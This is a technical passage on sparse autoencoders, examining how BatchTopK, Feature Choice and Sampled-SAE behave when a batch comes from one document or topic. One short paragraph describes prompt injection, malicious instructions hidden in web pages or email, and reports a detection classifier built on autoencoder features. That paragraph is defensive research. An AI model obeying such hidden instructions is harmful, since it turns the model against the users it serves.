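Mixing documents reduces the standard deviation far more than enlarging the batch does. If the 4,096 tokens come in equal numbers from m documents, each token shares a document with n/m − 1 others, and that number replaces n − 1 in the formula. With σ = 20 and ρ = 0.1, four documents of 1,024 tokens each give a standard deviation of 3.2. A shuffled training batch with about four tokens from each of a thousand documents gives 0.36, almost as low as for independent tokens.

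The formula uses one average correlation for all pairs of tokens in a document. If the correlation fades with distance, the average is lower over a longer stretch of text, so a larger batch helps somewhat more than it would if the correlation were constant. If the correlation between counts faded as slowly as the persistence of individual features that Luo and colleagues measured, going from 1,024 to 4,096 consecutive tokens would reduce the standard deviation by about a fifth, compared with a half for independent tokens. This is only an illustration, because the persistence of one feature is weak evidence about the total number of strong pre-activations.

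### Evidence that groups of tokens differ

The clearest measurement of differences between groups comes from image generation. *SAeUron* (2025), which removes unwanted concepts from a diffusion model, uses BatchTopK autoencoders trained with k = 32. Each image produces a 16 by 16 grid of activation vectors, so the average image has 256 × 32, or 8,192, active features. Most images were near that number, but a notable share had far fewer or far more. If the batch rule were applied to one image at a time, every image would have exactly 8,192.

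The same autoencoders also activated more features on patches in the centre of an image than on the background, and a batch from one image could preserve this kind of variation. Their training batches of 4,096 vectors were equivalent to 16 whole images. The result shows that groups can differ substantially under BatchTopK, but it doesn't provide an estimate for documents, because images and text may vary in very different ways.

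Evidence from language models is less direct. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) compared several autoencoders, including BatchTopK ones that used a fixed threshold at inference. For these, the average L0 on the evaluation data is the average number of features the threshold keeps. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 75.6 with a budget of 80 and 150.6 with a budget of 160. For CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, they trained on one image collection and evaluated on another, ImageNet, where the average L0 was 152.8 with a budget of 140.

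Applying the batch rule to the same evaluation data would have brought these averages back to k. In the CLIP example, images would have lost about 13 features on average. Part of the difference may come from an imperfect threshold estimate rather than the data. An average over a whole evaluation set also does not show how much individual documents or images vary.

He et al. found that their TopK autoencoders activate more features per token late in long documents than on the training data. The autoencoders use a threshold after training, so L0 can vary. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, eight times the length used in training, average L0 in the last 1,024 tokens was 55, compared with 50 on the training data. With a budget of 50, a BatchTopK batch of such late tokens would lose an average of five features per token. This fits the suspicion of Lubana et al. that later tokens have more to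 represent, although the long documents also came from a different collection than the training text.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) assumes that inputs need different numbers of features. A simple classifier estimates a text's complexity, and the autoencoder uses a larger k for complex texts. This design largely creates the link between complexity and the number of features, so the link doesn't establish how many strong pre-activations complex texts have under BatchTopK.

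Stępień and colleagues also question whether counting the scores above a threshold is the right way to measure how many features an input needs. They argue that several high scores may reflect redundancy or noise rather than distinct concepts. Their own autoencoder predicts a suitable number of features for each input. The number is high for cluttered images and images containing text, and low for single objects on plain backgrounds. If they are right about redundancy, a dense document could lose many activations but little information. The formula for the mean change would still be correct, since it counts activations, but the count would overstate the harm.

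### When BatchTopK becomes TopK

BatchTopK gives the same result as TopK when a batch contains one token or identical tokens. It can also do so when the tokens merely have similar scores. Ignoring ties, the two rules agree whenever every token's k-th highest score is higher than every token's (k + 1)-th highest score.

Both single-document batches in the three-token example meet this condition. In the dense document, the second-highest scores are 3, 3.4 and 3.1, and the third-highest are 2, 2.6 and 2.4. Every second-highest score is higher than every third-highest score, so each token keeps exactly two features even though no two tokens are the same. A real batch of thousands of tokens is unlikely to meet the condition, because it fails if any token's (k + 1)-th score exceeds another token's k-th score.

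A few identical tokens in a larger batch cause a different problem. Suppose k = 2 and the batch has three tokens, so it keeps the six highest scores. Two of the tokens are identical, with scores of 5, 3 and 2, and the third has scores of 4, 1 and 0.5. The five highest scores are 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, which leaves one place for two scores of 2. One copy therefore gets three features and the other gets two, and rounding errors may decide which copy gets the extra feature. Such ties are more likely in a batch of prompts filled in from one template.

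A very sparse document may not use the whole budget, because a feature counts as active only if its pre-activation is above zero. If the tokens average fewer than k positive pre-activations, BatchTopK selects them all, average L0 stays below k, and the cutoff equation has no solution above zero. BatchTopK still keeps every positive pre-activation that the fixed threshold would have removed.

### Swapping the rules after training

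"BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" (2024) describes an experiment in which autoencoders were trained on GPT-2 Small, some with TopK and others with BatchTopK, and then switched to the other rule without retraining. Each performed poorly with the other's rule. The paper concludes that the rule affects what an autoencoder learns in training, and that BatchTopK does more than pick out higher scores.

The BatchTopK autoencoder performed poorly when run with TopK. TopK gives each token exactly the features it would have in a batch of copies of itself, which is the most homogeneous batch possible. This suggests that an autoencoder trained with a shared budget can perform worse when that budget can't be redistributed between tokens.

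TopK removes all variation in L0 between tokens, whereas a single-document batch removes the variation between documents and leaves most of the variation within them. At the invented intraclass correlation of 0.1, differences between documents account for only a tenth of the variance in L0. A batch from one real document could therefore do far less harm than the swap.

Start-of-text tokens may also have made the swap look worse. Bussmann and colleagues used short sequences, which contain many of these tokens, and TopK makes each one use k features instead of very few. A batch of 4,096 consecutive tokens from a long document contains at most one, so any damage they caused in the swap would nearly disappear.

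*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, tested the opposite swap and found a milder effect. The researchers trained autoencoders with TopK, then replaced the rule with a fixed threshold. They varied the threshold and compared reconstruction error with that of TopK at the same average L0. The two rules did equally well when average L0 was below its value in training, but the threshold did worse when it was above.

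The same researchers also kept TopK but changed k after training. Error kept falling as k rose slightly above its training value, then increased substantially as k rose further. The 2024 swap probably did poorly because BatchTopK gives some tokens many more features than a TopK autoencoder has learned to use, even when the average stays at k. Training with two values of k at once, one four times the other, removed the difference between TopK and the fixed threshold. How much worse an autoencoder performs after a change of rule therefore depends on the range of L0 used in its training.

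Training with BatchTopK exposes an autoencoder to a wide range of feature counts per token, but this may not make it tolerant of the smaller shifts that a single document causes. The swap to TopK failed even though k lies well inside that range. The number of features may matter less than which tokens receive them, since a token that had ten features in training and now has 32 gains 22 that the autoencoder never learned to use on tokens of that kind.

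## Which features are suppressed and which are inflated

Running BatchTopK on a single document changes whether a feature is active only if its pre-activation lies between the fixed threshold θ and the batch cutoff c. The table shows a hypothetical token with five pre-activations and a fixed threshold of 1.5.

| Pre-activation | Fixed threshold 1.5 | Batch cutoff 2.0 | Batch cutoff 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
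| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 (suppressed) | 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 (inflated) |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When c is above θ, BatchTopK suppresses every feature with a pre-activation above θ but below c. When c is below θ, it inflates every feature with a pre-activation of at least c but no more than θ. BatchTopK, as Bussmann and colleagues define it, leaves the surviving values unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so inflation makes a feature fire more often but not more strongly. The extra activations are all weak, which lowers the feature's average strength when active. Suppression removes the weakest activations first, which raises that average.

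A batch has only one cutoff, so it can suppress features or inflate them, but not both. Lubana and colleagues make the same point in terms of optimisation, where a limit on active features acts like a penalty on each activation. TopK sets a separate penalty for every token, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. However, if a user splits a document into many small batches, the cutoff may be above θ in one batch and below it in the next.

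Inflation is easier to undo than suppression. A user who has only BatchTopK's output can remove the inflated features by setting every value at or below θ to zero. Suppressed features appear as zeros, as do features with no score, so recovering them requires the pre-activations.

Both errors are defined relative to the fixed threshold, which can itself be wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that a single cutoff can be too high for some features and too low for others. Suppose scores on a "tax" feature are reliable above 1, but scores on a "court" feature are reliable only above 2. A threshold of 1.5 would then miss some real mentions of tax and admit some false signs of courts. A batch cutoff of 2 would remove those false signs but miss more mentions of tax, so suppression is not always harmful.

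### Do a topic's own features crowd out the rest?

An intuitive argument predicts that homogeneous batches suppress features. In a batch about tax law, the features for tax and law take so many places that other features lose theirs. The argument has four premises:

- Topic features fire on most tokens in the batch.
- Their pre-activations are above the cutoff.
- They add to the usual number of strong features and do not replace others.
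- The features they displace are informative.

Some features stay active over long stretches of text, but they seem to be a minority. Luo and colleagues designed an autoencoder that learns how long to carry each feature's activity forward. Most features faded quickly, and only a small group lasted. The slowest 1 percent, about 160 of 16,384 features, tended to reflect broad subjects, while the fast ones often responded to word fragments or grammatical patterns. The slower features also fired more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, so a feature that follows the subject may be inactive on many of the words in between. Because this autoencoder can retain information about a subject without activating its feature again, features in an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder may fire more steadily.

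A lasting signal may also be too weak to pass the threshold. In the natural documents that Luo and colleagues examined, the signal faded after a feature fired, quickly for some features and slowly for others. A pre-activation that faded from 4.0 to 1.0, for example, would fall below the table's threshold of 1.5. A document on tax law keeps mentioning tax, which would renew the signal, but the signal from a subject mentioned only once might not stay above the threshold.

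Their test of prompt injection gives some support for this. Prompt injection means hiding a malicious instruction in a web page or email that an AI system reads. They trained a simple classifier to detect the instruction from feature activations at the end of the hidden text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. With features from ordinary autoencoders, the classifier's accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew.

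The argument depends most on whether topic features add to the number of strong features. A feature that fires strongly on every token takes one of the k places per token. With k = 64, that is 1.6 percent of the places, and ten such features take 16 percent. But a mixed batch may use just as many places for topic features, because its recipe tokens activate cooking features, its contract tokens activate legal ones, and BatchTopK ignores which feature a score belongs to.

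Write T for the number of topic features above θ on a token and O for the number of other features above θ. The cutoff for a large batch from document D rises above θ only if

E[T | D] + E[O | D] > k

The next table compares three invented tax documents with an average document, which has 10 topic features and 54 others per token.

| Document | Topic features | Other features | Total | Result with k = 64 |
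|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 54 | 64 | No change |
| Tax document 1 | 16 | 48 | 64 | No change |
| Tax document 2 | 16 | 54 | 70 | Suppresses 6 per token |
| Tax document 3 | 16 | 40 | 56 | Inflates 8 per token |

All three tax documents have more topic features than average, but only one loses features. In that document, BatchTopK removes the features with the lowest scores above θ, whatever they represent, so some of the six lost features may be weak tax features. In the third document, the topic features replaced more features than they added, and the cutoff falls.

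The best evidence that topic features replace one another comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025). They studied dense features, defined as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Some stay active continuously over long stretches of text, and when the main subject changes, the active member of the pair often switches, so each pair fills about one of the active-feature slots per token both before and after the change.

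These features do not have a fixed topic. In one text, a pair seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues tested this by steering the model along each feature's direction and having a second language model judge which feature's examples the output resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of outputs unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. Features that serve many topics would be about as common in a mixed batch as in one drawn from a single topic.

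This evidence covers only a small part of the dictionary, and none of these autoencoders used BatchTopK. No one seems to have measured whether ordinary topic features, such as one for tax law, raise the total number of strong features. Knowing that a batch has a single topic therefore isn't yet enough to predict whether its cutoff will rise or fall.

If the cutoff does rise, the displaced features could be informative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) provides a simple model of how this could happen. It describes an activation vector from one domain, in that case reasoning, as

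h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a direction that every example shares and g is random variation spread evenly over many other directions. Suppose a and b are both 1 and there are 100 other directions, each with its own feature. The shared feature always scores 1. Scores on the others have a standard deviation of only 0.1, although together they account for half of the vector's average squared length. A threshold of 0.15 keeps about seven of the varying features on a typical token. If the cutoff rises to 0.25, fewer than one remains on average, while the shared feature is unaffected.

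In a batch about tax law, the surviving feature would indicate tax law on every token, and most of the features that distinguish one passage from another would be gone. In the model, differences within a topic are assumed to be spread thinly over many directions, but a real document may have a few strong features that separate its passages.

### The activation lottery

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*. They argue that BatchTopK's shared budget creates an "activation lottery", in which features that fire rarely but very strongly crowd out potentially more informative features that fire often at moderate strength.

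In a batch of 4,096 tokens with k = 64, 262,144 activations are kept. A feature that fires on 2 percent of tokens accounts for 82 of them, or 0.03 percent, so rare features could displace many others only if there were a great many of them. But a feature that is rare in general text may be common in a batch from one topic. If a "tax deduction" feature fires strongly on half the tokens of a tax guide, it accounts for 2,048 activations, or 0.8 percent. Whether this raises the cutoff for keeping an activation depends on which activations it replaces.

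The evidence for the lottery is indirect. Oozeer and colleagues trained autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M and compared BatchTopK with a variant that lets only preselected features compete. The best versions of the variant had two to three times as many features active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They also did better on some probing tests, which measure how well a few features can identify a known concept. With five features per concept, one version of the variant reached 85 percent accuracy and BatchTopK reached 80 percent. With ten, BatchTopK was ahead by 88 percent to 86 percent. BatchTopK also left less of the variance unexplained, 2.5 percent compared with 4.7 percent for the variant.

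Oozeer and colleagues ran a more direct test on artificial data with four groups of features, combining high or low frequency with high or low strength. If the lottery is real, BatchTopK should recover the rare, strong features better than the frequent, weak ones. But the preselecting variant trained poorly on these data, and the paper does not report how many features from each group either method recovered. Oozeer and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no example constructed to make BatchTopK fail and no proof that the crowded-out features are easier to interpret. Because they compared what autoencoders learn in training, their results don't show which features a trained autoencoder would lose on a homogeneous batch.

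### Tokens with long activation vectors

There is stronger evidence that tokens with long activation vectors take extra places. Apart from the bias, a pre-activation is the product of three quantities:

length of the encoder's row for the feature × length of the activation vector × cosine of the angle between them

Doubling the length of the activation vector doubles all its pre-activations, even though its direction is unchanged. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that this length has little effect on the language model's predictions, because many models rescale each vector to a standard length before the next layer uses it. When they swapped the directions of random pairs of tokens, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

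One comparison used two autoencoders trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba: a standard BatchTopK autoencoder and a version based mainly on cosine similarity. Features from the two were matched if they fired on the same tokens and had similar directions. The standard autoencoder's unmatched features, about 56,000 of its 64,000 working features, fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. For the cosine version's unmatched features, the ratio was 4.7. On the tokens with the longest vectors, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the original vectors.

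A few tokens with extremely long vectors may account for much of this. The vectors on which the unmatched features fired averaged 48 times the mean length, and at most about 2 percent of tokens can have vectors that long. The unmatched features may also be more meaningful than they seem, since a language model could explain about a fifth of the features sampled from each autoencoder.

The problem also appears without a shared budget. On the probing test with one feature per concept, the cosine version beat the standard one by 11.8 percentage points under BatchTopK and by 5 to 7 points under TopK. TopK compares scores only within a token, where the vector's length multiplies every score equally and so has almost no effect on the ranking. The smaller gap fits the idea that competition between tokens causes part of the harm. The comparison isn't clean, though, because 92 percent of the standard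 autoencoder's features never fired under TopK, while every feature fired at least once under BatchTopK.

Naihin and Stambler compared tokens, not documents, but their account implies that a fixed threshold can keep more features than BatchTopK when all of a document's vectors are long. Suppose the fixed threshold θ is 1.5, k is 2, and an ordinary token has pre-activations of 3.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9. The threshold keeps two features. If the vector is twice as long and the bias is zero, the pre-activations become 6.0, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.8, and the threshold keeps all four. In a batch of similar long vectors, BatchTopK keeps only 6.0 and 3.6, the same two features as for the ordinary token. Multiplying every pre-activation in a batch by the same number does not change their order, so a difference in length shared by the whole document does not affect which features BatchTopK keeps.

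The two suppressed features had passed the fixed threshold only because the vector was long. If vector length is irrelevant to the features' meaning, the batch rule gives the better answer. It would also keep some features that the fixed threshold wrongly removes from a document of short vectors. But length does seem to matter sometimes. The standard autoencoder detected sentiment better than the recommended cosine version, which Naihin and Stambler take as a sign that length carries useful information in that task.

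The result is different if only a few tokens have very long vectors, as can happen with the fixed tokens of a chat template. Suppose one such token activates 1,000 features with k = 64. The other tokens still average 63.8 features each in a batch of 4,096 tokens, but only 56.6 in a single prompt of 128 tokens. A user who processes short prompts separately could therefore lose features because of one token unrelated to the topic.

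### Consequences for interpretation

A missing feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent. If a "late payment penalty" feature scores 1.7 on one clause of a contract and the batch cutoff is 2.0, the output omits the feature. Features this close to a cutoff can easily drop out even when the batch stays the same. In the TopK experiments in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrasing a text removed 94.1 percent of the active features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest from it. One feature just inside the limit of 128 fell to 155th place after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's meaning. Rare features were often close to the cutoff, and a researcher looking for something specific is likely to want them.

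A feature can also be inactive on text where it should fire because of feature absorption, in which a more specific feature has taken over part of its role. For instance, a "city" feature might not fire on "Paris" because the "Paris" feature already encodes that Paris is a city. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in a small BatchTopK autoencoder trained on artificial data. Absorption results from training, so switching to mixed batches would not remove it.

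A second mistake is to compare topics whose batches had different cutoffs. For example, a feature for cautious language might behave identically in legal documents and recipes, scoring 2.4 on 10 of every 1,000 tokens, 1.7 on 30 and 1.2 on 60. The table shows what a user would see if the legal batch had a cutoff of 2.0 and the recipe batch a cutoff of 1.0.

| | Both topics, fixed threshold 1.5 | Legal batch, cutoff 2.0 | Recipe batch, cutoff 1.0 |
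|---|---|---|---|
| Active tokens per 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Firing rate | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| Average strength when active | 1.88 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

The feature appears ten times as common in recipes as in legal documents, although its scores are the same in both. It also appears stronger in legal documents, because only its highest scores exceed the cutoff there. A user might conclude that legal writers rarely express caution but do so strongly when they do, even though the different cutoffs produce the whole pattern.

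Averaging firing rates over documents does not remove the problem. If half the documents are legal and half are recipes, and each document is its own batch, the average rate in this example is 5.5 percent instead of 4 percent. The two errors cancel only if the higher cutoff removes as many of the feature's scores as the lower cutoff admits.

*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) uses a count for each document that can avoid most of this suppression and inflation. To find the topics of a collection, it counts the tokens on which each feature's activation exceeds the 80th percentile of that feature's nonzero activations on the autoencoder's training data. If those training activations were calculated with the fixed threshold θ, the 80th percentile must be above θ, so inflated activations cannot enter the count. Suppression could still lower the count if a document's cutoff rose above a feature's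 80th percentile. Calculating the document's activations without the batch rule would prevent that.

### Do features near the cutoff matter?

One reply to these concerns is that suppressed and inflated features have low scores and so contribute little to the reconstruction. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) makes the underlying assumption explicit. It assumes that the highest scores probably make the most important contributions to the reconstruction, and calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. The paper treats choosing active features as dividing a limited budget and arrives at nearly the same rule as BatchTopK.

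Losing a single low-scoring feature often adds little error. In the simple case where each lost feature adds the square of its score to the error, losing a feature with a score of 1.6 adds 2.56, whereas losing one with a score of 5 adds 25. But small losses can add up. If a dense document loses 26 features per token, each with a score of 1.6, the error grows by as much as if each token had lost one feature with a score of about 8.

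Reconstruction also doesn't fully measure how useful a set of features is. Naihin and Stambler's standard and cosine autoencoders explained almost the same share of the variance, 77.0 and 77.1 percent, but the cosine version was 14.6 percentage points better at identifying concepts with a single feature. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* found that raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced the chance that a rare feature would stay active when the text was paraphrased, from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. The paper leaves open whether the features that drop out represent lost concepts.

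Features near the cutoff probably matter little to a summary of a contract's main subjects, because those subjects should produce many high scores. But they can matter in a search for a single penalty clause. If the penalty feature scores 1.7 and the token's 63 other active features have an average squared score of 9, it accounts for about half a percent of the total squared score. Losing it would hardly change the reconstruction but would cause the search to miss the clause.

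## Rules that limit each feature or preselect features by batch

BatchTopK fixes only the total number of activations in a batch. Two stricter rules also operate on the whole batch: Feature Choice fixes how often each feature fires, and Sampled-SAE lets only a small pool of features fire. No published experiment appears to have tested either rule on a batch from one document or topic, so their effects there are inferred from their definitions. Research on mixture-of-experts models has, however, measured a similar problem.

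### Matching tokens with features

Ayonrinde treats selection as matching tokens with features. A batch of B tokens and a dictionary of F features give B × F possible pairs, of which at most M may be active. TopK limits how many features each token can activate, while Feature Choice limits how many tokens can activate each feature. Mutual Choice limits only the total, so it keeps the M highest pre-activations regardless of which tokens or features they belong to.

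Mutual Choice is essentially BatchTopK, which appeared at about the same time, and Ayonrinde calls the two closely analogous. The main differences are in training. Ayonrinde added a loss term to help features that fire less often than expected, and scaled every activation vector to length 1. The scaling should stop tokens from getting more active features just because their vectors are long, but a dense document would still lose activations when it is the only document in the batch.

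### Feature Choice on a single topic

Feature Choice keeps each feature active only on the m tokens in the batch where its pre-activation is highest, so each feature has its own cutoff in each batch. In the simplest version, m is the same for every feature and equals M/F, the total number of active token-feature pairs in the batch divided by the number of features. Ayonrinde trained on batches of 1,536 tokens with 0.8 percent of token-feature pairs active, which makes m about 12.

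Suppose all 1,536 tokens in a batch come from a tax guide and a "tax" feature is relevant to every one. The feature fires on only 12 of them, even if it scores high on the rest. A "cooking" feature must also fire on 12 tokens, so it fires on the 12 where its score is highest, however low that score is. The next table shows a smaller case, with four tokens and a limit of two tokens per feature.

| Token | Tax score | Cooking score | Feature Choice keeps | Fixed threshold of 1.5 keeps |
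|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.1 | Tax | Tax |
| B | 3.5 | 0.4 | Tax, cooking | Tax |
| C | 3.2 | 0.2 | Neither | Tax |
| D | 3.0 | 0.3 | Cooking | Tax |

Feature Choice drops the tax feature on two tokens where a fixed threshold would keep it, and activates the cooking feature on two tokens where the threshold would not. BatchTopK can't do both in the same batch. With the same budget of four activations, it would keep the four tax scores, as the fixed threshold does.

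Discarding negative scores limits the inflation. In the TopK autoencoders that *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* examined, the lowest selected score is often negative when k is large, and a ReLU step after selection sets negative scores to zero. If Feature Choice used the same step, a cooking feature with only five positive scores in the tax guide would fire five times and leave its other seven places empty.

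When a feature uses all its allowed activations in every batch, its firing rate is always the same. Counting activations would then not reveal what a document is about, because a tax feature would fire, say, 12 times in a tax guide and 12 times in a cookbook. Only the strength of the activations and the tokens on which the feature fires would differ.

Feature Choice is probably more sensitive to homogeneous batches than BatchTopK is. BatchTopK is affected by how much documents differ in their total number of strong pre-activations, while Feature Choice is affected by how much they differ in their use of each feature. The persistence that Luo and colleagues measured suggests that many features depend on the document.

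The variance formula for batches from one document shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a feature would fire on 1 percent of tokens overall, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 in its firing. If each batch contains 1,536 tokens from one document, the standard deviation of the feature's natural firing rate across batches is about 3.2 percentage points, more than three times its allowance. In mixed batches of independent tokens, it would be about 0.25 points. The correlation is invented, but with the same value in the earlier BatchTopK example, the average L0 changed by only about a tenth.

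### Unequal allowances

Equal allowances are unrealistic even for mixed batches, since some features are useful far more often than others. Ayonrinde found that feature frequencies in OpenAI's public autoencoders roughly follow a Zipf distribution, the pattern that word frequencies follow in English. The main version of Feature Choice therefore ranks features by frequency and gives the feature of rank i an allowance of

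mᵢ ∝ 1 / (i + β)^α

Ayonrinde estimated α at about 1 and β at about 6.8 for autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. The table uses these values for a dictionary of 6,144 features, with 1,536 tokens and an average of 49 active features per token. It rounds allowances down, as Ayonrinde's algorithm does.

| Frequency rank | Allowance in tokens | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,432 | 93% |
| 10 | 665 | 43% |
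| 100 | 104 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.7% |
| 6,144 | 1 | 0.07% |

These allowances reduce the problem by letting a feature that is useful almost everywhere fire almost everywhere. They also allot fewer activations to rare features, so those ranked below 1,000 account for about a quarter of all activations, compared with 84 percent under equal allowances.

However, the allowances reflect how often features fire on average, which differs from how often they should fire in a tax guide. If the tax feature has rank 100 and is relevant to half the guide, it fires on 104 tokens when it should fire on 768. If a cooking feature has a similar rank, it has about 104 places to fill in the tax guide, up from 12 under equal allowances. The Zipf version can therefore inflate a common but irrelevant feature more than the uniform version does.

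Ayonrinde reports that Zipf allowances beat equal ones by more than 10 percent on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text from the reconstructions. Forcing features to fire at the wrong rates therefore seems to make reconstructions worse, and a homogeneous batch would force wrong rates even on an autoencoder with Zipf allowances. The 10 percent figure doesn't estimate how much worse such a batch would make them, because Ayonrinde trains the autoencoders with Mutual Choice and then fine-tunes them with Feature Choice, all on shuffled activations, so they can adapt to their allowances before the comparison.

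Feature Choice's quota also helps prevent dead features, which are features that never fire. Ayonrinde found none, even in dictionaries of 34 million features. But the quota largely ensures this result by reserving places for every feature, so the result doesn't show that each activation is useful.

### Evidence from mixture-of-experts models

Ayonrinde describes Feature Choice as directly analogous to Expert Choice, a rule for mixture-of-experts models. These language models contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Expert Choice gives every expert the same number of tokens in each batch. Many other models use a training penalty that pushes the router towards equal numbers. If all the tokens in a batch come from a computer program, both methods tend to send some of them to experts better suited to other text.

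Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, tested whether this harms the model by training a model with 3.4 billion parameters and applying the penalty over groups of different sizes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Tokens over which the penalty balances experts | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| A small group of 4 sequences | 8.167 |
| The full batch of 512 sequences | 8.038 |
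| A random sample from the full batch, as large as the small group | 8.041 |

The random sample removed nearly all of the disadvantage without using more tokens, so the small group did badly because its text lacked variety. Balancing over small groups also prevented experts from specialising. Models trained this way used their experts at similar rates for code, mathematics and literature, while in models that balanced over the full batch, the rates clearly differed by subject.

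An exact quota does not seem harmful in itself. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts and compared four balancing methods, including one that gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens. All four worked well when they balanced over enough sequences, and the number of sequences mattered more than the method.

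These results support the concern about Feature Choice, but they come from training. Qiu and colleagues' models learned to route tokens under the penalty, whereas a Feature Choice autoencoder would learn from mixed batches and receive homogeneous ones only after training. The models also had tens of experts with equal targets, while an autoencoder has thousands of features that naturally fire at different rates.

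### How Sampled-SAE preselects features

The researchers who described the activation lottery designed Sampled-SAE to reduce it. The rule works in three steps:

1. Score each feature on its pre-activations across the whole batch.
2. Keep the k × ℓ highest-scoring features as a pool, where ℓ is a number the researcher chooses.
3. Apply BatchTopK within the pool and set all other features to zero.

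A larger ℓ makes the rule more like BatchTopK, and the two are the same when the pool contains the whole dictionary. When ℓ is 1, the pool has k features and the budget covers k activations per token, so every token can activate every feature in the pool. More generally, a feature in the pool fires on 1/ℓ of the tokens on average, or one token in five when ℓ = 5.

One method scores each feature by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the batch. A feature with value a on q tokens and zero elsewhere gets a score of a√q. The table gives this score for four invented features in batches of 4,096 tokens.

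| Feature | Value when active | Active tokens, mixed batch | Active tokens, tax guide | Score, mixed batch | Score, tax guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 2 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 91 | 91 |
| Tax | 3 | 4 | 2,048 | 6 | 136 |
| Cooking | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Late payment penalty | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If a feature needs a score of 20 to enter the pool, the tax feature enters only in the tax guide. The penalty feature enters neither pool, even though its value on one token is the highest in the table, because it would need a value of 20 to reach that score from a single token. The rule can therefore suppress very strong activations, whereas BatchTopK suppresses only those between the fixed threshold and the batch cutoff. When the rule excludes a feature, weak activations of features in the pool may take its places in the budget.

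A mixed batch also excludes the penalty feature, so homogeneity does not cause its loss. A small pool might even work better for a homogeneous batch, because 300 features can cover more of one tax guide than of a thousand unrelated documents. But if many features recur throughout the guide, they raise the score needed to enter the pool and can exclude features needed in only one passage.

Choosing the pool at random ignores the batch, so the topic doesn't affect which features enter. Entropy scoring measures how evenly a feature's activity is spread over the tokens. Selecting for high entropy favours shared features even more strongly than the L2 norm does, because a feature active on only one token has zero entropy.

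### Results on Pythia-160M

The Sampled-SAE experiments used activation vectors from the middle of Pythia-160M, taken over 25 million tokens from the Pile. The dictionary had 65,536 features, and k was 60. Training ran for 50,000 steps with batches of 4,096 tokens, which used each token about eight times. Values of ℓ ranged from 1 to 100, so the pool ranged from 60 to 6,000 features.

The L2 version with ℓ = 5 showed its clearest gain over BatchTopK in finding a known concept with a single feature, reaching 74 percent accuracy compared with 68 percent. With two features per concept, both reached 76 percent. A random pool reached 69 percent with one feature, so choosing the pool by activity accounts for most of the gain over BatchTopK. A version based on a squared score has exactly the same results as the L2 version at every number of features, so it shouldn't count as separate support.

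BatchTopK did better on other measures. The entropy version left 31 percent of the variance unexplained and the random version 14 percent, both far more than BatchTopK. BatchTopK also learned more similar features when training started from different random values. The average similarity between its runs was 0.28, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the Sampled-SAE versions. The unstable Sampled-SAE runs on artificial data used only 10,000 examples to learn 1,024 features, so they may be weak evidence about larger runs.

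### Replacing the rules with thresholds

The three rules differ in what a fixed threshold can reproduce.

| Rule | Fixed in every batch | Effect of a homogeneous batch | Can one global threshold replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Total activations | Suppresses or inflates features, but not both | Yes, closely for large mixed batches |
| Feature Choice | Activations of each feature | Suppresses features common in the batch and inflates those rare in it | No, each feature needs its own threshold |
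| Sampled-SAE | Total activations and size of the pool | Favours shared features and removes excluded ones from every token | No, a threshold does not reproduce the pool |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that BatchTopK autoencoders use one global threshold at inference. This cannot reproduce Feature Choice, because its cutoffs differ between features. The cutoff might be 4 for a common feature and only 0.8 for a rare one. A global threshold of 1.5 would then make the common feature fire too often and the rare one too rarely.

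Ayonrinde says that a user can apply the training rule to an inference batch, but that for a single token or sequence it may be better to estimate a threshold and use it as JumpReLU does. The paper does not explain how to estimate the threshold or whether each feature should have its own, and it links to no code. The advice also does not address batches of many sequences on one topic, such as a thousand tax articles.

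Levinson replaced the batch rule with a separate threshold for each feature, using 5 million tokens to find the threshold that matches the feature's usual firing rate. The same procedure could give a Feature Choice autoencoder thresholds that match its allowances on mixed data.

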